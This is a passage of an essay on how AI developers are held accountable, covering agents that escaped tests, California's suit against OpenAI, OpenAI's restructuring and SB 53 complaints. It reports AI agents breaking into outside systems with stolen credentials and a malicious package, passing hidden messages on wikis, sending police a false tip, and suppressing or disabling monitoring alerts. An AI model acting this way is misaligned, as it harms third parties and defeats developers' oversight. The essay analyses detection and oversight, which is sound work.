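Hugging Face had a lot to lose, because its customers trust it with their code and data, and it had the staff and software to keep watch. The organizations that Anthropic's models breached may have had less to lose and fewer means of keeping watch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the models got in by basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In the most serious case, a model accessed a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27. When it published its account, it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything.

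But security skill doesn't guarantee that an organization will notice an intrusion. One of the three was a security company. Its scanner, which checks new software packages for malware, installed and ran a malicious package that a Claude model had put online. The model then used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. OpenAI has skilled security staff and a strong reason to protect its own network, yet it took six days to notice that agents were breaking into it, while Hugging Face took less than three.

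The size of the attack probably helped Hugging Face detect it. If each action by an intruder had an independent one in 10,000 chance of setting off an alarm, 17,000 actions would have an 82% chance of setting off at least one, while 500 actions would have a 5% chance. Anthropic's three incidents involved a total of six test runs, while IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports about 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack. If this is right, small intrusions can still empty a database, but victims are less likely to detect them than large, clumsy ones.

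The damage to DseWiki was easy to notice. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents then made more than 15,000 as they used it to trade answers to test questions. According to Business Today (2026), the moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and spent a few minutes or more every evening for six weeks deleting them, which added up to tens of hours. The moderator had a real grievance and acted on it, but deleting the pages, the obvious response to spam, did nothing about whoever was writing them.

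The Philadelphia police had even less reason to investigate. A Claude model that was trying out example tasks on random webpages filled in a form on the department's site for unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. The site marked the message as spam and detectives never saw it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic found the message in its own records on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable", as The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports, but they had held a copy of the message since July. It was sensible to ignore it, because tracing the sender of every junk tip would leave the department little time to investigate murders.

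### Tracing an intrusion to a developer

Hugging Face had a log of the attack, a security team and outside forensic specialists, but it couldn't identify the developer because intrusion logs don't include the name of the company responsible. Its list of possible culprits also didn't mention an AI developer's own test, which few people would have suspected before July. Its complaint to the FBI therefore stopped at the second step of the monitoring chain until OpenAI came forward.

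Outsiders did trace the agents on DseWiki. They included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a financial trader turned AI researcher. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that they found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agents. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and some 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards.

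These clues were persuasive together, though none would be enough alone, since anyone can pick a username and many companies rent computers from Microsoft. OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published the story on September 4, but has not said when it found out. Reuters' sources say that officials had known for weeks, and that some investigators who wanted to look more widely met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation.

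After the researchers published what the agents wrote, others could search for the same phrases and usernames elsewhere. Within five days, six groups of investigators had found more than ten other sites, including a wiki for high school chemistry students, as Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. One group counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. "We have no idea how much is out there," she said. Volunteers with a list of at least 14 sites could read the messages but mostly couldn't tell which company had been running the agents, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

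These researchers had lost nothing themselves, as far as anyone has reported. The wiki's moderator had a grievance but mistook the agents for spammers, and the people who identified the agents acted out of concern or curiosity. The pollution complaints in China showed the same split between people with a grievance and people who could name the culprit. The moderator's self-interest produced some useful evidence about when the posts began, but no complaint against OpenAI. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had still not been in touch.

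### What only the developers could read

DseWiki was unusual because its edit history was public. The researchers used it to rebuild the deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE. For most of the other incidents, the decisive evidence was in a developer's private logs. Everything known about the breaches by Anthropic's models comes from Anthropic, which found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic what the message on their website was. Even Hugging Face, which had the best records of any victim, needed OpenAI's records to find out who had attacked it.

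Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and says the announcement was the reason. It stopped its hacking tests the same day, found all three incidents by the next day, and published them on July 30. OpenAI's announcement had in turn followed Hugging Face's, so one victim's alarm led, within two weeks, to the discovery of three unrelated break-ins. This is Olson's exception for a member with a large stake. Hugging Face acted to protect itself, and organizations that had never checked their logs benefited.

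That sequence might have started without Hugging Face, because OpenAI's alert of July 19 concerned its own network. But OpenAI would then have had to work out on its own where else its agents had been, and announce it with no victim already talking to the press. In a letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress pointed out that the earliest breach went undetected for about three months, until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. Anthropic had software that monitored its models in real time, but it told Reuters that a misunderstanding with a partner had left these tests unmonitored.

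Anthropic's July review missed the false tip, which dates from July 18, five days before the review started. The tip came from a different kind of test, and Anthropic took two more months to find it. An inspection finds problems only where the inspectors look, and Anthropic, the company being inspected, chose where they looked.

Outsiders have had little chance to check what happened. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risks, work at its offices for a total of six days. METR and Redwood Research say that they took no payment and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so they could say a good deal about how the agents behaved but couldn't verify OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal,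 told Fortune that such groups also have to stay on good terms with a company to be let in again. The Fortune article, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), also notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident.

European law is stricter. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. Officials may therefore have known about the incident before the public did, while the moderator who spent those evenings deleting pages may have known no more than the public.

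### California sues OpenAI

Hugging Face stayed on friendly terms with OpenAI afterwards. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models so that Hugging Face could defend its own systems. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the intrusion came from a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and, on November 16, from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

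Bonta had opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time he sued. The public did not know about the other two-thirds. No victim, journalist or volunteer could have produced the total of more than 80, because it depended on the company's records and on an official with the power to demand answers.

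The 80 cases are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, and far fewer than 80 are confirmed attacks on other organizations. It is unclear how many had an outside victim. The complaint names some victims other than Hugging Face, including the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites from which agents allegedly took non-public data in June. Bonta's office thinks the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

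California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. It also claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim suits a risk spread across everyone who uses the internet, most of whom could not show a court a loss of their own.

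The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of this size. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more than the penalties.

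OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehavior by agents, the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta have both said their models broke into real systems during tests. In September, Bonta said his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But a problem that other companies share can still be a violation, and OpenAI's reply doesn't explain the gap between 27 and 80. No court has ruled on any of the claims yet.

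### What the companies changed

Both developers made changes long before California sued. OpenAI delayed some training, isolated its tests more thoroughly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use software tools. It says this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face if it had been running in July. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

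Anthropic built a system that detects when a model tries to leave a test or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After finding the false tip, the company shut down the testing process that had produced it. The company is also changing how it trains its models, Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

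These changes apply to all the companies' relevant tests, so they go well beyond compensating one victim. They also rely on the developers to notice escapes. Hugging Face improved its own alarms, which now reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, but nothing in either company's list would help a small firm or a wiki moderator recognize an agent.

An incident on September 20 gave an early indication of how well OpenAI's new arrangements work. California alleges that an agent escaped from a training run and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, compared with days in July. But the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

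## The challenge to OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, before Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its escaped agents, he and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had to decide whether to let the company restructure. OpenAI had begun as a charity that promised to benefit all of humanity, and dozens of nonprofits urged Bonta to intervene. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and now ran a competitor, sued the company.

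OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most paid work better than people can, benefits everyone. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary and capped investors' returns. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would own part of the business but no longer control it.

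### Enforcing a promise made to everyone

In US law, a charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue it for abandoning its purpose. This protects charities from constant lawsuits. OpenAI's nonprofit is meant to benefit all of humanity, so without this rule about eight billion people could sue it. Few would bother, because the stake the nonprofit eventually received, about $130 billion, is worth roughly $16 per person.

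State attorneys general do most of the enforcement instead. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, so Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, represents its beneficiaries under state law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Bonta, had authority because his office supervises charities that operate or hold assets in California, even if they incorporated elsewhere.

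Private persons can sue only in limited circumstances. A charity's directors may be able to sue, as may a donor whose gift came with enforceable conditions. California can also let someone sue on the state's behalf as a relator. The attorney general has to agree first, whereas a relator under the False Claims Act can start a case without the government's permission. Bonta's office refused Musk's application in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

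### The petition and OpenAI's reversal

On April 9, 2025, more than 50 California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups petitioned Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate OpenAI. LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation led the group, and some members had first written to him in January (the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*). They wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to independent organizations. Their precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)).

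The petitioners had suffered no loss that a court would recognize, but some may have had something to gain. If OpenAI had given tens of billions of dollars to independent charities, Californian foundations and nonprofits would have been obvious candidates to manage or receive the money. That prospect was too uncertain to work like a bounty, and nothing suggests it was their main reason for acting.

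On May 5, less than four weeks after the petition, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) said it made this decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with both attorneys general. Ten days later, its lawyers told Bonta that the plan the petition opposed no longer existed, and that the petition's legal arguments resembled those of competitors who stood to gain from OpenAI's downfall.

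The petition didn't start the official scrutiny, though it probably made it harder for Bonta to approve the original plan quietly. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, six months before the petition arrived, and Bonta had already asked OpenAI for information. Jennings's office says she and Bonta prompted the reversal. OpenAI's only acknowledgment of outside pressure is the phrase "civic leaders", which could include people who never signed the petition.

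### What California and Delaware obtained

In late October 2025, the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised plan. The table is based on a comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose signatories include a former OpenAI employee and staff of two nonprofits that had campaigned against the restructuring.

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
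|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the business? | Yes | No | It appoints directors, can remove them, and must approve safety decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

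The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings but can't join the board. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its mission, meet regularly with the attorney general's office, and give 21 days' notice before it lets the business change owners or alter its mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense.

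Not For Private Gain calls this a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Its main concern is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the nonprofit's board is supposed to supervise decisions its members made as directors of the business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2026 that the two boards still shared all but one member. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have two nonprofit directors who do not sit on the business's board.

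Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The committee that can delay a model belongs to the nonprofit, which also has a financial reason to favor speed. The nonprofit receives the extra shares only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

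An official who represents humanity also has interests of his own. Californians elect Bonta, and the first commitment in his memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California. The document also mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, but a beneficiary in Kenya gains nothing from OpenAI staying in California. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's assurances about staying helped it win approval.

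### Can a rival act for the public?

In Federalist No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that a constitution should not depend on the virtue of officials. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." If each branch of government has the power to resist the others, and its officials have personal reasons to do so, their rivalry protects citizens who aren't paying attention. Athens relied on something similar when it let men prosecute their enemies.

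Musk had a strong motive and plenty of money. He had contributed $38 million to OpenAI through an intermediary, left its board in 2018 and founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He could also argue, as no ordinary beneficiary could, that his donations had created a trust he could enforce, though OpenAI disputed this.

But Madison's officials check one another by defending their own powers, whereas a business rival gains from anything that weakens its competitor. In early 2025, OpenAI raised $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, which could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. A lawsuit that only delayed the restructuring could therefore have helped xAI, even if OpenAI had broken no promise.

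Rivalry may still have helped the nonprofit. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for it, when its planned stake in the business was reportedly worth about $30 billion. In its counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid". The stake was eventually valued at $130 billion. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the offer must have made $30 billion harder to defend as a fair price. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was then considering giving the nonprofit special powers over the board, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. If that was the reason, Musk's attempt to buy the nonprofit helped it keep control.

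### The trial of *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in 2024, and the trial began in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He accused OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to remove Altman, undo the 2025 restructuring and award damages. The Free Press Journal puts the damages he sought at $150 billion, while SFist puts them at between $79 billion and $134 billion.

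On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The law allowed three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022 (International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026)). Musk said he had not understood what OpenAI was doing until 2023, and that suspecting a theft "is not the same as someone stealing it". OpenAI replied that a co-founder should have known much earlier.

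The jury found that the claims were filed too late, so under the instructions on the verdict form it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise (Mondaq, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

Relying on rivals can also mean that a lawsuit comes too late. Rivals have the strongest reason to sue once they are competing, and by then the time limit on an old breach may have run out. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, but Musk did not have a competing AI company until 2023, though he may be telling the truth about when he learned of the harm.

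Musk promised to appeal, though Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would have a hard time. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes a law professor who says that an advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court. Musk also couldn't normally appeal until the court had dealt with the whole case, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. The day after the verdict, he asked Gonzalez Rogers to make an exception. In Mondaq's account, which runs to August 2026, she had not yet granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

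In July the judge sent the remaining disputes to a mediator. If Musk and OpenAI settle, they can choose terms that suit them both, and the people the charity is meant to benefit will have no say.

### What came out in court

The trial made hundreds of pieces of evidence public, including Brockman's personal work journals and private text messages between executives. Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness (WSOC-TV). The board had cited a lack of candor when it fired Altman in 2023, but the trial required former directors to answer questions about it under oath.

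Bonta and Jennings also collected information during their reviews, but they announced the terms they had won without publishing a comparable record. In his memorandum, Bonta says he relied solely on information that OpenAI gave him and asserted was true. The petitioners had no power to demand documents. Brockman's journals came out in open court only because an opponent could afford years of litigation.

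Some of the evidence embarrassed Musk. OpenAI showed that he had agreed in 2018 that it probably needed a for-profit arm with major investors. Text messages suggested that he and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had discussed working against OpenAI, which competed with both their companies. The public learned about both sides because each wanted to discredit the other.

The lawsuit revealed much less about safety. Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI. Most of the evidence was about what the founders had said to one another. A donor's lawsuit requires that evidence, but OpenAI's other beneficiaries would want to know more.

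### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

While Musk's case was heading to trial, OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand information from its nonprofit critics. At least seven had received subpoenas by October 2025, including the San Francisco Foundation and Encode, an AI policy group that had supported Musk's side in court (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025). The Midas Project, which also files complaints about AI safety, said OpenAI wanted all of the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and others (The Decoder).

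OpenAI suspected that Musk or other competitors were secretly backing these groups. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon said that the subpoenas sought evidence of conflicts of interest and that Encode had made itself part of the dispute by siding with Musk. In July OpenAI had also filed a complaint with California's political ethics commission against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which supported a bill that could have hindered the restructuring. Reyner (2025) reports that the complaint alleged lobbying violations and hidden ties to Musk. It is unclear whether the commission acted.

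OpenAI's suspicion of its competitors was reasonable. Meta had written to Bonta to oppose the restructuring, and the trial later revealed the texts between Musk and Zuckerberg. But OpenAI's public statements about the nonprofits offered little evidence of secret funding. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused them of dodging questions about their donors. According to The Decoder, Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI struggled to believe in people who "actually care about this". The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said his group had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

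Knowing who funds an alarm is useful, since the legislator in Lupia and McCubbins's model judges a speaker partly by his interests. But OpenAI could have asked about Musk's money without demanding a group's correspondence with reporters. A small nonprofit has to spend staff time and legal fees on a broad subpoena even if it has nothing to hide. Johnston also said that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project after reading news coverage of the dispute. Even when one critic would be enough, such burdens make it less likely that anybody acts, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

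The subpoenas did not silence the best-known targets. An official at the San Francisco Foundation criticized the October deal on the day OpenAI announced it, and staff of Encode and another subpoenaed group signed Not For Private Gain's statement in November. Groups that decided to keep quiet would be much harder to identify. Many nonprofits also have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because its foundation gives grants and is now one of the richest in the world.

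### How other institutions resist challenges

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, examined 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. They chose the cases from an incident database, earlier research and news reports, and stopped when new cases no longer added anything to their categories. They identify six kinds of resistance:

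| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements |
| Deny or play down harm | New York police denied working with the facial recognition company Clearview AI, until reporters showed otherwise |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that people who had lost hours of home care had to complete its own appeals process before suing |
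| Defend the system | The British prime minister called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | Idaho claimed that its formula for setting care budgets was a trade secret |
| Concede little, or late | Amazon appealed a fine and kept up the disputed practice in the meantime |

OpenAI's winning defense against Musk belongs in the third row, because Pi and colleagues include time limits on challenges there. A response can appear in this table without being improper or in bad faith. Time limits, for example, also protect defendants from having to answer old accusations after memories fade. The subpoenas don't fit any row well, since they make criticism more burdensome without answering it. The study covers only publicly visible disputes, most of them prominent, so it can't show how common any of these responses is.

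Pi and colleagues found that even well-organized coalitions tend to stall when the harm lies in the future and their demands threaten an institution's core interests. Both conditions applied to the restructuring, yet OpenAI made concessions, probably because two officials had legal power over the deal and OpenAI had a workable alternative. It could raise money as a public benefit corporation while the nonprofit kept some control.

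Winning a commitment is also easier than getting an institution to carry it out. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace its budget formula and still hadn't finished in 2026. The only parties to OpenAI's agreement with California are the nonprofit and the attorney general, so if OpenAI falls behind on its commitments, the petitioners will have to persuade Bonta or his successor to act, as they did in 2025.

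## Watchdog groups acting on risks that everyone shares

The nonprofits that petitioned Bonta over OpenAI's restructuring wanted to protect charitable assets that already existed. Other groups want officials and judges to act on a catastrophe that may never happen, such as an AI model escaping its developer's control or helping someone make a biological weapon. A novelist or a bereaved family can sue over a loss they have already suffered, but nobody has yet been harmed by a catastrophe of this kind.

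Each person has much more at stake here than the customers with the $2 charge did. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing her, and she values her life at $10 million. Her expected loss is $100,000, so a $500 complaint would easily be worth filing if it were sure to remove the danger. But if the complaint has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, it is worth only ten cents to her. Staff at watchdog groups can spend months on such complaints because it is their job.

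### What California makes developers publish

California's SB 53 gives watchdog groups documents to check and protects some whistleblowers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws.

Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what precautions it takes and how it responds to incidents. The company largely decides what to promise, but the law requires it to keep its promises. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

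When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify what it removed. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

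Other information goes only to officials.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Risk assessments of a newly released model | Everyone, in summary |
| Risk assessments of models the developer uses internally | California's Office of Emergency Services, in summary |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services; from 2027, the public gets an anonymized yearly overview |
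| Employees' reports to the state | The attorney general; from 2027, the public gets an anonymized yearly overview |

An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments of internal use public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so an agent that escapes and copies a company's database might not count.

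Another type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. That might qualify, but outsiders can't use California's public records law to find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because such reports are exempt.

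Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office does not have to review their reports, although it must review those from developers. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

The attorney general also works for a state that benefits from the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a watchdog group can't count on every attorney general to do the same. OpenAI argued in August that the rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

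### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous promise

The Midas Project made its first complaint under SB 53 about a month after the law took effect. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. This was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its own policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its framework "ambiguous" but said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, which it calls long-range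 autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

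OpenAI was more cautious about hacking than about autonomy. Its safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, says the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity but treated it as High anyway. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the extra safeguards even on the company's own reading. That makes the complaint more persuasive, but a court might still accept a company's interpretation of its own unclear sentence.

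Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires only that a company pick a safety plan, follow it and tell the truth about it. But complaints like this one could lead companies to write vaguer frameworks, since it is easier to show that a developer missed a specific safeguard promised by a specific date than that it failed to take "appropriate" measures.

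The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no penalty over the complaint.

### The missing risk levels for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. It covers four types of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI defines three tiers for each risk except manipulation. A model in the lowest loss-of-control tier deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A model in the middle tier can reliably evade many methods of detection. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is escaping human control.

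In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published these tiers for any major model since. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article, lists a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it still considers the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the new framework explains how its practices meet regulators' requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the older framework.

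According to the Midas Project, however, the older framework has no separate rating for loss of control. OpenAI's documents on Astra discuss whether people can control the model and describe a system that monitors it for misbehavior in real time. But a reader who doesn't know the model's tier can't tell whether these are the precautions OpenAI promised for that tier.

OpenAI says in the framework that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, uses them "where appropriate and practicable", and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. These statements do not expressly commit it to publishing every tier, and it has not defined any tiers for manipulation.

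The Midas Project has a stronger argument under SB 53 itself, which requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. If an assessment places a model in the middle tier for loss of control, a summary that omits the tier leaves out the main result. OpenAI could answer that it described most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory and that the law requires only a summary. A court could reasonably side with either. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the court found one violation per release, and $9 million if it counted each missing tier in the three categories that have tiers.

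The attorney general has not announced any action over this complaint either. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports, but nothing suggests that the Midas Project's complaints prompted it. The caption of the resulting lawsuit, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. Bonta does allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, the same kind of accusation the Midas Project had been making since February.

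### What a small group can check

The Midas Project needed only to compare OpenAI's framework with the company's published safety reports to make its September complaint. A few careful readers can do this without a leak, a subpoena or an injured client. They can also notice when a company publishes a report late or changes a promise without announcing it.

But they can't tell why the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them, or it may never have assigned any, which would be a more serious breach of its framework. The Midas Project also couldn't repeat the tests that led OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

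Models that a company hasn't released are even harder to check. After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston told Fortune (2026) that on "a plain reading" of the Preparedness Framework, the model responsible had reached the highest danger level. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's specific questions about this. Johnston could raise the point only because OpenAI had disclosed the attack. SB 53 would not have required a public report on an experimental model.

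Even an official with subpoena power can struggle to get answers. In his complaint, Bonta accuses OpenAI of responding with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### Proposition 64 and the need for a loss

A group that doesn't want to wait for the attorney general can try to sue the company directly, but it needs standing, which in federal court means showing a concrete injury of its own that has already happened or is imminent. This requirement keeps judges from ruling on every policy that somebody dislikes. It also excludes most people who fear a future catastrophe, because they share the danger with everyone else and can't show that it is imminent.

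California's courts don't have to follow the federal rule. The state's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and until 2004 any person could sue under it on behalf of the general public without having lost anything, much as any Athenian citizen could prosecute for the city.

In California, as in Athens, some people abused this right. The Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, sued hundreds of auto repair shops and restaurants, often over minor violations, and then offered to settle for cash. In November 2004, voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private lawsuits under this law to people who had suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they were suing over. Public prosecutors can still sue without showing a loss.

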